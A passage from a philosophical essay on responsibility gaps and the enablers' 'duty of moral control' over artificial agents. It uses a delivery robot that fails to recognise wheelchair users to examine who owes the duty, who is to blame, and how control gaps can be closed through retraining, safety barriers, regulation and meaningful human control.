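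The list would also be inaccurate. A human courier may refuse to swerve into the path of a lorry to save a child, because her own life counts. The robot has no life to protect, and its makers should be willing to lose it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves warn against treating human beings as the standard for artificial agents, which they call the anthropomorphic mistake.

A more promising starting point is the *enabler's own duty not to harm people*. The delivery firm ought not to injure pedestrians, whether with a van, a falling sign or a robot. Once the robot has turned the corner, the firm can do very little to avoid injuring the people the robot meets, so it has to secure that ability while the robot is still in the workshop. The principle then has one agent again, because the firm is the S that ought to prepare at t1 and ought not to injure people at t2. The robot's braking is how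 the firm fulfils its own duty.

This repair requires first-order duties to be understood broadly. The firm must respect people's privacy as well as avoid injuring them. Otherwise, nobody would be at fault if a robot photographed people through their windows without injuring anyone. Different enablers also have different duties. A city official who licenses the robots does not injure anyone when one of them hits a wheelchair, but she has a duty to protect people who use the pavement, and she must make sure the city remains able to protect them.

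A last possibility is to assign the first-order duties to the whole system of machines and people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest something like this for semi-autonomous machines. They treat the machines and their operators as one system that should emulate moral control. If the delivery firm is a moral agent, its robots could be parts of it, much as its vans and switchboard are. The system's duties would then be real, because the firm would have them. But the firm is also the enabler, so this is the same answer as saying that the duties are the enabler's own.

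The two repairs give different results when no organisation is behind the machine. Suppose three strangers have each written part of the robot's software, a hobbyist has assembled it, and a neighbour has put it on the street. They have no shared procedure for making decisions, so they do not form an agent that could have a duty. The philosopher Stephanie Collins has argued that people in such situations can have a duty to form a group that can act. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* applies her idea to researchers in nanotechnology. Collins's conditions include that the task is morally pressing and that either nobody yet has a duty to do it or too many of those who have that duty are failing to do it.

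Her idea shows that a duty to prepare can exist before anyone has the duty it prepares for. But it doesn't fully cover the robot case, because the group that people form can take on the duty, whereas the robot will never have one, however well its makers prepare it. The enabler's own duty is therefore the best foundation. As-if duties remain a convenient way to describe what the robot has to do, but they don't explain why anyone must build it that way.

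### Oversight as the duty itself

If the first-order duty belongs to the firm, one may wonder why a second level is needed at all. Perhaps closing the gap is simply how the firm avoids harming people. Baum and colleagues argue for a view of this kind. They agree with Hindriks and Veluwenkamp that the task is to close a control gap and make the risk acceptable, rather than to find someone to blame. But they derive the duty from the role of the person in charge of an AI system, whom they call the principal. Their argument has three premises:

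1. People have duties, because of their roles, to guard against the harms that their activities impose on others. A driver must guard against collisions and a surgeon against harm during an operation.
2. The instructions a principal gives to her AI system set out what her own role requires her to respect and protect.
3. When the activity consists in running such a system, guarding against harm *consists in* writing those instructions, monitoring the system and revising them.

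Baum and colleagues conclude that to oversee the system is to fulfil the duty to guard against harm. Oversight is not a separate task that resembles fulfilling the duty or makes it possible. People who design a scheme of oversight and only then ask who is responsible need some way to link the two, and Baum and colleagues think that missing links are one source of supposed responsibility gaps. No link is needed if overseeing the system already fulfils the duty.

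This claim has two limits. First, merely following the procedure does not count, so a principal who files reports without reading them has not fulfilled her duty. Second, a principal who has fulfilled it is free of further duties only *in that role*, and other people still have their own. The organisation that uses the system must assign a competent overseer, and the provider must supply a system that someone can oversee.

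The third premise is doubtful as it stands. In Baum and colleagues' example, the research leader's software assistant keeps declining students' requests for supervision because they come at short notice. She could revise its instructions, but she could also tell her students to phone her when something is urgent. That would protect them too, but it is not a way of instructing, monitoring or revising the assistant. Baum and colleagues could reply that it changes the conditions under which the assistant works. But then almost anything that prevents harm would count as oversight, and the premise would be true only because "oversight" was defined so broadly.

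Even if the premise holds, Baum and colleagues limit their claim in a way that leaves room for the second-order duty. A provider that supplies a system nobody can oversee leaves the overseer unable to do her job. The provider's duty is to ensure that she can fulfil hers, which is the structure Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe. This case also avoids the difficulty about machines, because the overseer is a person with real duties. The view of Baum and colleagues therefore fits the principal well, since in her case keeping control and guarding against harm are hard to tell apart. The second-order description fits those, such as the provider, who make it possible for her to keep control.

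### Is the duty redundant?

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's standard of acceptable risk for machines raises a similar doubt. If an agent has a control gap exactly when its conduct poses an unacceptable risk, then a firm that imposes no unacceptable risk through its robots has already closed every gap and has nothing more to do to achieve moral control.

The duty requires no additional action from such a firm, so in that sense it is redundant. It is still worth stating, just as it is worth telling drivers to check their brakes even though they already have a duty not to drive dangerously. But nobody should count it as an extra duty when judging how much wrong someone has done. A driver who endangers people by neglecting worn brakes has not committed a second, equally serious wrong by neglecting the brakes.

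The duty of moral control is most useful for extending responsibility to people who make dangerous conduct possible without engaging in it. For example, a laboratory that certifies robots for sale does not put them on the street itself. If its wheelchair test is so lax that dangerous robots pass, it would be a stretch to say that the laboratory imposed the risk, but it has clearly failed to do its part in keeping the robots under control.

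### Two firms with the same gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that a machine can have a latent gap without having violated any first-order obligation. Suppose that two firms use the same delivery robot in similar cities, and both have been warned about wheelchairs and have done nothing. The robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting each wheelchair user it meets, and each firm's robots have met 700 of them. Each firm then has about a one-half chance of having hit nobody (0.999^700 ≈ 0.5), so chance alone can explain why one firm has a clean record and the other has broken a woman's leg.

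The lucky firm has already done wrong by exposing 700 people to a danger it had no right to impose. If only injuries counted, the firm could not know whether its conduct was permissible until it saw who got hurt, so the duty could not guide anyone in advance.

It is less obvious whether the unlucky firm has committed one wrong or two. It did the same things as the lucky firm, but it owes the injured woman an apology, an explanation and her medical costs. The lucky firm owes nobody these things, which suggests that the unlucky firm has committed a second wrong. A third firm has closed the gap, so that the chance of a collision is one in a million, but its robot also breaks someone's leg. If causing an injury were always a wrong, this firm would have committed one too, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the sober driver's comparable accident as within the range of acceptable risk. The first-order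 duty is then best understood as a duty *not to injure people by exposing them to unacceptable risk*.

On this reading, the third firm has breached neither duty, the lucky firm has breached the duty of moral control, and the unlucky firm has breached both. But the unlucky firm's two breaches come from a single failure. It wronged the woman, and the lucky firm wronged nobody in that way, but the unlucky firm behaved no worse. The city should be as ready to take the lucky firm's robots off the street as the unlucky firm's.

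Baum and colleagues point out that luck can also enter earlier, in whether a principal's instructions cover the situations that later come up. Two equally careful teams might collect street footage on different days, and only one might film a wheelchair race. The other team's robot then has a gap through bad luck. If a reasonable test would have revealed the gap, the team breached its duty by not running that test. If no reasonable test would have revealed it, the robot still has a gap, but the team has not yet breached any duty. Its duty to fix or withdraw the robot begins when the team can find out about the gap.

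### How strong is the duty, and what if it conflicts with others?

A duty that exists for the sake of other duties can hardly matter more than they do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking someone's leg is less serious than certainly breaking it, so in a single encounter the duty to remove that chance is weaker than the duty not to break a leg. But firms rarely deal with just one encounter. If a fleet meets 10,000 wheelchair users a year at that rate, the firm can expect about ten such collisions a year. At one in a million, it can expect one a century. At the higher rate, the firm's duty to close the gap across its fleet is nearly as strong as a duty not to injure ten people every year.

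A hobbyist who takes the same robot out for one afternoon imposes the same risk on each person it meets. Whether a gap exists depends on the risk per encounter in that setting, so he too should leave the robot at home. But it would take much less to justify his outing, because the reasons needed to override the duty grow with the number of people exposed.

The duty is pro tanto, which means that it counts in favour of an action but can be overridden. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because his mother needs urgent care. His duty to his mother justifies breaking the promise.

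Suppose the delivery firm has promised to bring insulin to 40 housebound patients. Fixing the wheelchair fault will take its engineers six weeks and most of the firm's money. If the robots stay in the depot, the patients will go without insulin. The firm should close control gaps to keep people from getting hurt, so it would be perverse to let 40 people come to serious harm for the sake of that aim. If there were no other way to deliver the insulin, the firm could justifiably keep a few robots running for the patients until it found one.

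Real conflicts of this kind are probably rare. The firm could hire bicycle couriers, or send an employee to walk beside each robot that carries insulin. Its other parcels can wait. Lack of money is a poor excuse for running the whole fleet, because leaving the robots in the depot costs the firm income but does not use up the funds for repairs. If the firm took on the patients without any backup, Marcus's principle applies to that earlier decision. The firm ought to have avoided having to choose between the patients and the people on the pavement.

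The insulin case seems better described as a conflict of duties, though one could also say that the patients' need raises the level of acceptable risk and so removes the gap. If the firm overrides a duty to the wheelchair users, some moral residue remains, and the firm should at least warn them, slow the robots down and end the arrangement as soon as it can. If there was never a gap, the firm owes them none of this, and their complaint disappears too easily.

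### Does a regress threaten?

If engineers ought to ensure that a robot can brake, they may also have a second duty to ensure that they can fulfill the first, and a third to ensure that they can fulfill the second. Ruth Barcan Marcus was interested in such stacked duties. 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (2)* explains that logicians write O for "it ought to be that", so OOA can mean roughly "you ought to see to it that you do what you ought to do". Immerman notes that in one system of this logic, OA always implies OOA. Applying the rule again gives OOOA, and so on without end.

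A single action may satisfy an endless list of duties, so the length of the list is not in itself a burden. The worry is that each preparation has to come before the thing it prepares for. An engineer who ought to test the robot on Friday might need to book the track on Wednesday, get approval on Monday and persuade her manager the week before. If the series never stopped, some preparations would have been due before she was born, so she could not have done them.

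The chain of duties ends when somebody reaches a step she can already take. If the engineer can already phone for approval, she has met any further duty to make herself able to phone. In most organisations the chain is only a few steps long. A firm that can still withdraw its robots can end it sooner, since leaving them in the depot takes almost no preparation.

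## Who owes the duty, and who is to blame when it is not met?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the duty of moral control to an artificial agent's enablers, and also to the agent itself if it is a moral agent. But enablers control different things, from a machine's design to the roads it runs on.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that everyone who develops or uses a self-driving car shares a general obligation to guard against collisions, and that each also has obligations that fit their position and skills. Software engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must try unusual situations, and interface designers must make the car's state clear to the people inside. Executives must not let commercial goals crowd out safety. Users must keep to the prescribed limits and stay alert if they may have to take over.

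In the delivery robot example, the engineers can add footage of wheelchairs to the training data, and the manufacturer can refuse to ship the robot until they do. The delivery firm, which deploys the robots, chooses how many go out and on which streets. The city can close its pavements to them. A customer who orders a parcel controls almost nothing, so expecting her to check the robot's software would be unreasonable. A hobbyist who buys a robot and sends it out himself is both a user and a deployer, so he has a deployer's duties.

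The duty to close the gap or not deploy therefore falls on several parties, each of whom can do only part of it. An engineer may be able to fix the robot but have no authority to withdraw it. The firm can withdraw it even if nobody knows how to fix it. A junior engineer who can do neither can still report the fault to someone who can. None of them is excused from doing their part because another failed to do theirs. If the manufacturer ships a robot that the firm knows cannot detect wheelchairs, the firm must keep it indoors.

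Unlike an autonomous machine, a semi-autonomous one has operators. Suppose the firm hires a supervisor to watch the robots on a screen and stop them when something goes wrong. She owes attention and a quick response because she controls the stop button, but she does not control the training data or how many robots the firm gives her to watch.

### Companies as agents

A company may owe the duty as well, if it is an agent in its own right. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a three-person committee votes separately on three questions and ends up imposing a pay cut that every member opposes. The same could happen at the delivery firm. Its three directors have agreed to launch the robot if, and only if, a majority finds that it meets each of three conditions:

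| | Does it detect people? | Does it brake in time? | Can staff stop it? | Should the firm launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A firm can launch a robot that every director thinks unsafe, and each director can truthfully say afterwards that they thought so. Pettit concludes from such cases that people must hold the firm itself responsible. David Copp argues that if every member of an organisation has an excuse or a justification, and yet somebody must be to blame, then the organisation is to blame and must therefore be a moral agent.

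Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject Copp's inference. An organisation that responded only to prudential reasons would be exempt from blame, as a young child is, no matter how strongly people felt that somebody should be blamed. They treat companies as moral agents, but they don't think a company can become one because people need someone to blame.

The directors also have a duty that does not depend on whether companies are agents. They adopted a procedure that can override their unanimous opinion, and they could have required a final vote on the launch itself. The company's own duty continues when the directors change. If all three resign, the company still has the robots, the records and the money, and a new board cannot treat the fault as someone else's responsibility.

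### Could the machine owe the duty?

In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), Christian List tentatively defends the view that a machine could be a morally responsible agent. He argues by analogy with companies, which are not human either but can pursue goals and, if suitably organised, form judgements about right and wrong and act on them. If a machine could do the same, there would be as much reason to consider it responsible.

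Carissa Véliz argues against this in "Moral Zombies" (2021). She holds that algorithms lack the understanding that responsibility requires because they feel nothing, and an agent must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. In her view, an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached. She argues that a being that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

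If Véliz is right, the comparison with companies supports List less than it seems to. A company has no feelings, but its members do, and they can bring their understanding of pain to its decisions, whereas the robot has no members who could do this. List could reply that responsibility requires only the ability to judge and act well, whatever produces it. The question would then be whether an agent without feelings could respond reliably to moral reasons, in new situations as well as familiar ones.

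In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) considers Thomas Hellström's suggestion that machines which learn from rewards and penalties respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze compares penalising such a machine to retraining a dangerous dog, which may improve the dog's behaviour but does not treat it as a member of the moral community. Goetze also does not think that programming moral rules into a machine would give it moral understanding, which requires the ability to reflect critically on the rules.

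Goetze wrote before language models could discuss moral reasons at length. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Kilov and colleagues in which such models did well on ready-made ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features from a lot of irrelevant detail. This is a weakness in what Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity, and better models may overcome it. That would strengthen List's case but would not answer Véliz's objection, which does not depend on test scores. It might not satisfy MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke either, since they also require that others can blame or punish the agent.

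If a robot were a moral agent, it would owe moral control itself, but its enablers would still owe it too. A haulage company that lets a drunk employee drive cannot defend itself by saying that he is a moral agent. Moral agents can also be weak-willed or malicious, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wonder in a footnote whether a machine with full moral agency might be too. Blaming the machine would also not give its victims everything they need, because an AI system that cannot hold money cannot pay compensation, as Da Silva points out.

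As a fallback, List would keep machines out of high-stakes settings unless the machines themselves, or the people who represent them in law, can answer for their conduct. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that this settles who answers for the harm without giving anyone more control over the machine. The enablers have the same duty whether or not machines can be moral agents, so they have no reason to wait until that question is settled.

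### Direct and indirect blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set three conditions for blame. The person must be a moral agent, must have done the act or caused the outcome, and must have known, or should have known, that it was wrong. A drunk driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but he is still to blame for the crash because he is to blame for getting into the car. They call this indirect blame, and they hold that someone who sabotages another person's car can also be indirectly to blame for the crash that follows.

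Enablers can be to blame both directly and indirectly. If the delivery firm's engineers negligently leave the robot unable to recognise wheelchairs, they are directly to blame for the control gap. If the robot then breaks someone's leg, the engineers are also indirectly to blame for the injury. If the gap stays latent, only the direct blame applies. In their 2023 paper, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp had already named designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as candidates for indirect blame.

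Operators, by contrast, may have an excuse because of the gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe an industrial plant where the safety officers and facility managers fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The people running that part of the plant are involved in the accident, but checking those measures is not their job. Similarly, bad management can leave staff short of supplies or under so much pressure that they make mistakes. When the enablers are to blame and the operators are not, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take this as a sign, though not proof, that the organisation has a control gap.

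A supervisor has a good excuse for failing to notice a wheelchair user if the firm gave her sixty robots to watch, but not if she had four to watch and fell asleep. If she knew that sixty was too many and told nobody, she is to blame for keeping quiet, though the firm is more to blame for assigning her that many.

A harder problem is how much the enablers must have been able to foresee. The drunk driver is to blame even though he did not foresee the particular cyclist he hit, because he could foresee that kind of accident. Similarly, anyone who sends armed drones over villages can foresee that they may mistake a civilian for a fighter. Goetze imagines a squadron of autonomous drones that mistakes a mountain village for an enemy compound and kills a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. He concludes that nobody is clearly to blame, since the programmers may never have imagined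 this situation and the commander may have had no way to predict it, but the kind of harm was foreseeable. Goetze's doubt has more force where even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, but there Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that nobody deserves blame.

### Are responsibility gaps incoherent?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that there can be no such case:

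1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. No human being can be blamed for it.
3. Where blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. There is a reason to attribute blame only where it is possible to do so.
5. Fitting blame can therefore always be attributed.
6. So 1 and 2 contradict each other.

Premises 1 and 2 restate the definition. Premise 3 follows from how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the word "fitting". Premise 4 is the most substantive. It applies "reason implies can", the general principle that nobody has a reason to do the impossible, which Bart Streumer has defended. For example, nobody has a reason to travel back in time and prevent a shipwreck, however much good it would do.

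The last step does not quite follow. In line 5, blame can be attributed, but not necessarily to a *human being*. If a company is a moral agent, its conduct may deserve blame that none of its members deserves, in which case 1 and 2 are both true. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves say that blaming the company would close such a gap. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the artificial agent cannot be blamed either. This premise is true of machines if they are minimal agents, so the repaired argument still applies to the delivery robot.

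Premise 4 also depends on what "can" means. It must mean that blame can be attributed correctly, to someone who deserves it, because in another sense people can blame anything. Xerxes had the sea whipped for bad weather, an example Goetze uses to show how pointless it is to blame a computer.

A defender of responsibility gaps could still argue that reasons persist when nobody can act on them. Kiener quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that an unmet reason "does not evaporate" when it is too late to comply, but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but failed to should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, an unmet reason to blame someone might survive as a reason to compensate the victim.

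But Gardner's idea does not refute premise 4. The next best thing is something people *can* do, so the surviving reason is consistent with the principle. Also, the parent in his example could have gone to the beach, whereas in a responsibility gap there was never anyone who deserved the blame. The defender needs a reason that was impossible to act on from the start, which is much harder to find. Buckwalter and Turri found that participants attributed obligations to people who could not fulfil them. This suggests that people may ordinarily accept such reasons, though the finding concerns obligations, not reasons to blame.

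Rejecting the definition is easier. Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility there should be according to people's robust intuitions and how much can be assigned under leading theories. Such a mismatch is not contradictory, since people may want to assign more blame than anyone deserves. The incoherence argument does not apply to gaps of this kind, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have to show instead that the intuitions are mistaken.

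They offer three explanations of the mistake. Their *no-blame point* is that something can be bad, or even wrong, without anyone being blameworthy, because people can have justifications, excuses or exemptions. Their *indirect-blame point* is that people who find no one to blame at the time of the event may have overlooked someone's earlier actions. This also answers Pettit's worry that people could escape blame by hiding behind an artificial agent, because someone who sets up a machine to do wrong, so as to avoid blame, is to blame for setting it up.

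The third explanation is the *anthropomorphic mistake*. Sparrow observes that a human who did what an autonomous weapon might do would face a war crimes charge. Johannes Himmelreich builds this comparison into his definition of a responsibility gap, which arises when a minimal agent does something that nobody is responsible for, but that a human would be responsible for if they had done it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a young child is a better comparison, because a child is not yet a full moral agent either. When a toddler breaks a vase, nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap. An adult who let a toddler drive a lorry would be to blame, but the blame would be indirect.

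### What remains of the gaps

Those who believe that responsibility gaps exist can say that the problem is often too little blame rather than none. *Responsibility Gaps* notes that some people are partly responsible in the standard cases. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a ship that has a trained crew and routine but sloppy maintenance, and takes an approved but relatively risky route. The ship sinks, partly because of defects in the ship and the crew, and crew members die. On traditional accounts, no individual or group is fully responsible for so much harm.

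Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would reply that the size of a disaster does not determine how much blame there is to assign. Even a shipwreck may result from a few small lapses. The earlier example of the two delivery firms supports their view, since the unlucky firm behaved no worse than the lucky one.

People may also need things other than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is a set of problems. In Da Silva's summary, only one of these concerns culpability, and another is that members of the public may be unable to get an explanation for a decision that affects them. The incoherence argument does not apply to this second problem, because an official can owe someone an explanation without being to blame.

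In *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon connect the debate to an older disagreement about how "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, bear on responsibility. They locate the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in advanced technology. According to Da Silva, John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and sometimes welcomes them, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the anguish of making it. That would not be a reason to welcome a *control* gap, since a machine that makes tragic choices should make them well.

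In 2024 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks thought philosophers would be better off without the notion of a responsibility gap. In 2025 Veluwenkamp called the current concept defective but wanted to keep it in revised form, as epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. There would be an epistemic responsibility gap if the delivery firm kept no record of who approved the training footage. Somebody may be to blame for the lack of wheelchairs in it, but nobody can find out who. There would be a control misalignment if the engineer who understands the fault had no power to recall the robots, while the manager who had that power didn't know about the fault. Better records would help with the first problem, but the second requires the firm to give somebody both the knowledge and the authority.

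### Responsibility without fault

Kiener also denies that there is a responsibility gap, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible. He means responsible in the sense of *strict moral answerability*, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has harmed. A person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

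His main example comes from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would show a shocking lack of respect if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear what happened and what precautions he took. His answer can be short, but he owes it even if they already know that he was careful. This differs from strict liability in law because evidence that he took care can clear him of blame.

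Kiener applies the idea to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol wrote the software, which sometimes misclassifies a brief clearing as safe conditions and speeds up the car. Dan, the owner, bought fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was at fault, but both are answerable for it. Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. A smaller contribution may weaken Dan's obligation to answer for the crash, but it does not remove that obligation.

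When so many people are answerable, it may be impractical to demand an answer from every engineer, tester, consultant and user, but it would be arbitrary to pick only a few. Kiener suggests that suitable people can *take* responsibility, which gives others permission to hold them answerable without injustice. Baum and colleagues see the problem as deciding in what order to ask people who are all fully answerable. An injured pedestrian could reasonably start with the delivery firm, since it put the robot on the street, and let the firm get answers from its suppliers.

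Kiener's account of answerability explains what a firm owes when it has closed the gap and its robot injures someone anyway. But answerability cannot replace the duty of moral control, because it arises only after someone has been harmed and presupposes an earlier obligation to guard against that harm. Kiener also claims that a fair practice of answering for harm would make blame unnecessary unless an inquiry revealed fault. That seems right for Carol and Dan, but negligent engineers would owe more than an explanation.

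Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame, but argues that computing professionals should take responsibility anyway. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, the child's parents should apologise and help clean up. Goetze calls the parents' relation to the child's behaviour *moral entanglement*, which arises when it is unclear where one agent's agency ends and another's begins. Developers are entangled with a machine because they choose its training data and goals and decide when its training is complete. If the machine causes harm, they should explain what happened, help to make amends and correct the system. If it does good, they can take some credit.

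Goetze argues that people have stronger reasons to take responsibility when the connection is more important to their identity. This is plausible for parents, but it seems to give a bored engineer weaker reasons than a devoted one who wrote the same code. Goetze's other argument, that computing professionals are in the best position to anticipate and correct harm, avoids this result and fits the duty of moral control better.

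In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) places responsibility on the people who voluntarily gave up control and expected to benefit personally. The delivery firm meets both conditions because it chose to put a learning machine on the street and hoped to profit from it. Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person.

That claim depends on what counts as a benefit. Suppose a retired programmer gives away navigation software and loses control of the copies. If the pleasure of helping people is a personal benefit, the second condition excludes almost nobody who acts voluntarily. If only money or convenience counts, she may escape responsibility even though she gave up control just as a company would. Expected profit is a sensible basis for deciding who should pay compensation, but it matters less for the duty of moral control, because a charity's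 robot has to brake for wheelchairs just as a company's does.

### Whom do people blame?

*In the loop, out of sync*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, reports two online experiments with a total of 780 participants. They read about an AI system that sorted hospital patients by urgency and wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who died a preventable death. The participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

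In the first experiment, 260 participants each read one of three versions, in which a human had to authorise the system's decisions ("in the loop"), a human intervened only when necessary ("on the loop"), or the system ran without human control once deployed ("out of the loop"). Ratings of the AI system were practically the same in all three. Ratings of the people hardly differed between "in the loop" and "on the loop", a distinction that scholars and regulators emphasise. Both differed from "out of the loop", by more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board.

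The second experiment, with 520 participants, used the same three versions but also varied whether the system met or failed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first is that the system follows the reasons relevant people consider decisive, and the second is that its behaviour can be traced to someone who understands it. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system failed these conditions. The effects were statistically significant but modest, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board (partial eta squared of 0.021 and 0.034). Ratings of the AI system and the nurse did not change significantly.

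Participants blamed the designers and the board more when the system was badly designed, but they did not blame the nurse noticeably less. This is awkward for Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view that a control gap can excuse operators. Participants may have thought she should have caught the error anyway, or they may have focused on the person closest to the patient. Both experiments used the same kind of medical error, so people might judge operators in other settings differently.

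The paper argues that rules may lose legitimacy if they assign responsibility in ways people find unintuitive. That is a reason to explain such rules well, but ratings of blame do not determine who owes a duty. Participants judged a case in which a patient had already died, but the hospital owed its patients a safe system before any of them arrived. The ratings also could not give the nurse any power over the software. If the board could have delayed the system's launch and she could not, the board had the duty to delay it, however many people blamed her.

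## How can a control gap be closed?

Enablers can close a control gap by raising the control an agent has or emulates, or by changing its design or surroundings so that it needs less. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two methods for each approach. Enablers can raise control by securing moral agency or by providing meaningful human control. They can reduce the control an agent needs through safety engineering or social control.

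Securing moral agency will not help the delivery robot's engineers, because nobody knows how to make such a robot a moral agent. It can help the delivery firm, though. If complaints from wheelchair users end up in a call centre, managers can send them to an engineer with the power to recall robots. Moral agency isn't always enough, since the drunk driver is also a moral agent. Enablers therefore have to create an agent's moral control and keep it at the right level.

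For a minimal agent, the aim is to make it emulate moral control better. The simplest way to do this with the robot is to retrain it on footage with many wheelchairs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks focus on semi-autonomous machines, whose human operators can improve the machine's decisions if they have the right kind of control over it. The delivery firm could hire a supervisor to do this. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend the method to organisations, where people's roles must fit together or information will never reach the person who needs it. This is the same repair as sending the complaints to an engineer, so the first two methods are largely the same for a company.

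Safety engineers surround a machine with barriers. Proactive barriers prevent an unwanted event, and reactive barriers limit the damage afterwards. For example, a sensor at the entrance to a hazardous area of a building site can check for a tag in each worker's helmet, which is a proactive barrier. A backup generator that prevents data loss in a power cut is a reactive one. The delivery robot could have a simple distance sensor that stops the motors whenever anything, whether a bench or a person, is within a metre of its front. It could also have a padded front and a switch that cuts the power at the first touch.

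Social control works through rules about where and how a machine may run. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention drones that must stay away from built-up areas, and online casinos that need a certificate from a security testing company. A city could confine delivery robots to a few wide streets, or license only those that pass a wheelchair test. A rule that every robot must carry the distance sensor would combine social control with safety engineering.

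### Does lowering the requirement close the gap?

If the engineers halve the robot's speed and pad its front but don't change the recognition software, the robot will still mistake a wheelchair user for a bench. One might say that the firm has made the control gap less dangerous without making it any smaller.

The definition does not support this description, because it only compares the control the robot has (C) with the control it should emulate in a given setting (R). Either raising C or lowering R far enough closes the gap. The robot has no gap in the fenced warehouse because R is low enough there.

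The two directions are also hard to separate. Halving the robot's speed lowers R, because a slower collision does less harm. It also raises C, because the braking distance falls to about a quarter, which gives the robot more power over whether it hits anyone. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) suggests separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists and pedestrians, and presents this as a way of achieving meaningful human control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably call it a way of needing less control.

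Some shortfalls remain even when injuries fall. A well-padded robot that keeps nudging wheelchair users off their path injures nobody, but it still treats them as obstacles, and they can fairly complain. The firm has lowered R, though perhaps not far enough.

In a worse case, a city bars wheelchair users from every pavement where the robots run. This closes the gap, because the robots no longer pose a risk to them, but the city has plainly done wrong. The best response is that the city has met the duty of moral control but breached another duty by taking the pavement away from people to suit a delivery firm. Enablers therefore owe the people around a machine more than closing the gap.

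The duty is therefore to make the risk acceptable, and giving the machine more control is one way to do that. Wheelchair users have a claim not to be endangered or pushed aside, but this does not entitle them to a more perceptive robot, so the firm may choose any fair method that works. Some methods are more durable than others, however. A robot that recognises wheelchairs will usually still do so on the next street, but one that depends on low speed and wide pavements has a gap again as soon as someone raises the speed limit. A firm that relies on such conditions must keep checking that they hold.

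### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many scholars and governments agreed, although nobody had explained in detail what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed an account by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's concept of guidance control. They treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and ask whether that whole process responds to reasons and belongs to someone.

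Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that a human "in the loop" is enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome, but lacks the information and options to influence it well. Another person may have plenty of causal power and still misjudge what the system can do. They therefore set two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have varied with the truth. Let P be "there is a person in the robot's path". The robot tracks P if:

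- were P true, the robot would register a person;
- were P false, it would not.

These conditions concern situations the robot may never have encountered, so a record without failures cannot show that it meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a delivery robot might have learned to recognize people as upright shapes with moving legs, and would then fail to recognize somebody in a wheelchair. No real system is perfectly reliable, so somebody must also decide how reliable the robot needs to be for its purpose.

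*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon that fails this condition although everyone involved means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate what the weapon can do.

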